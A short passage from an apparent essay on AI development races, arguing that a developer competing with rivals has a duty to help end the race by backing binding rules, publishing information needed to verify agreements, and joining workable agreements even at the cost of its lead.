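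A developer in a race also has duties that it would not have if it were alone. The most important is to help end the race, because in the three-firm example an agreement could remove six times as much risk as one firm's exit. A developer should therefore support rules that bind both it and its competitors, publish what others need to verify an agreement, and join a workable one when it is offered, even if the terms mean losing its lead. The cigarette companies showed that fierce rivals can cooperate for decades when it is in their interest. A developer that says it would slow down if the others did, but opposes each practical way of getting them to, loses most of its excuse for racing.
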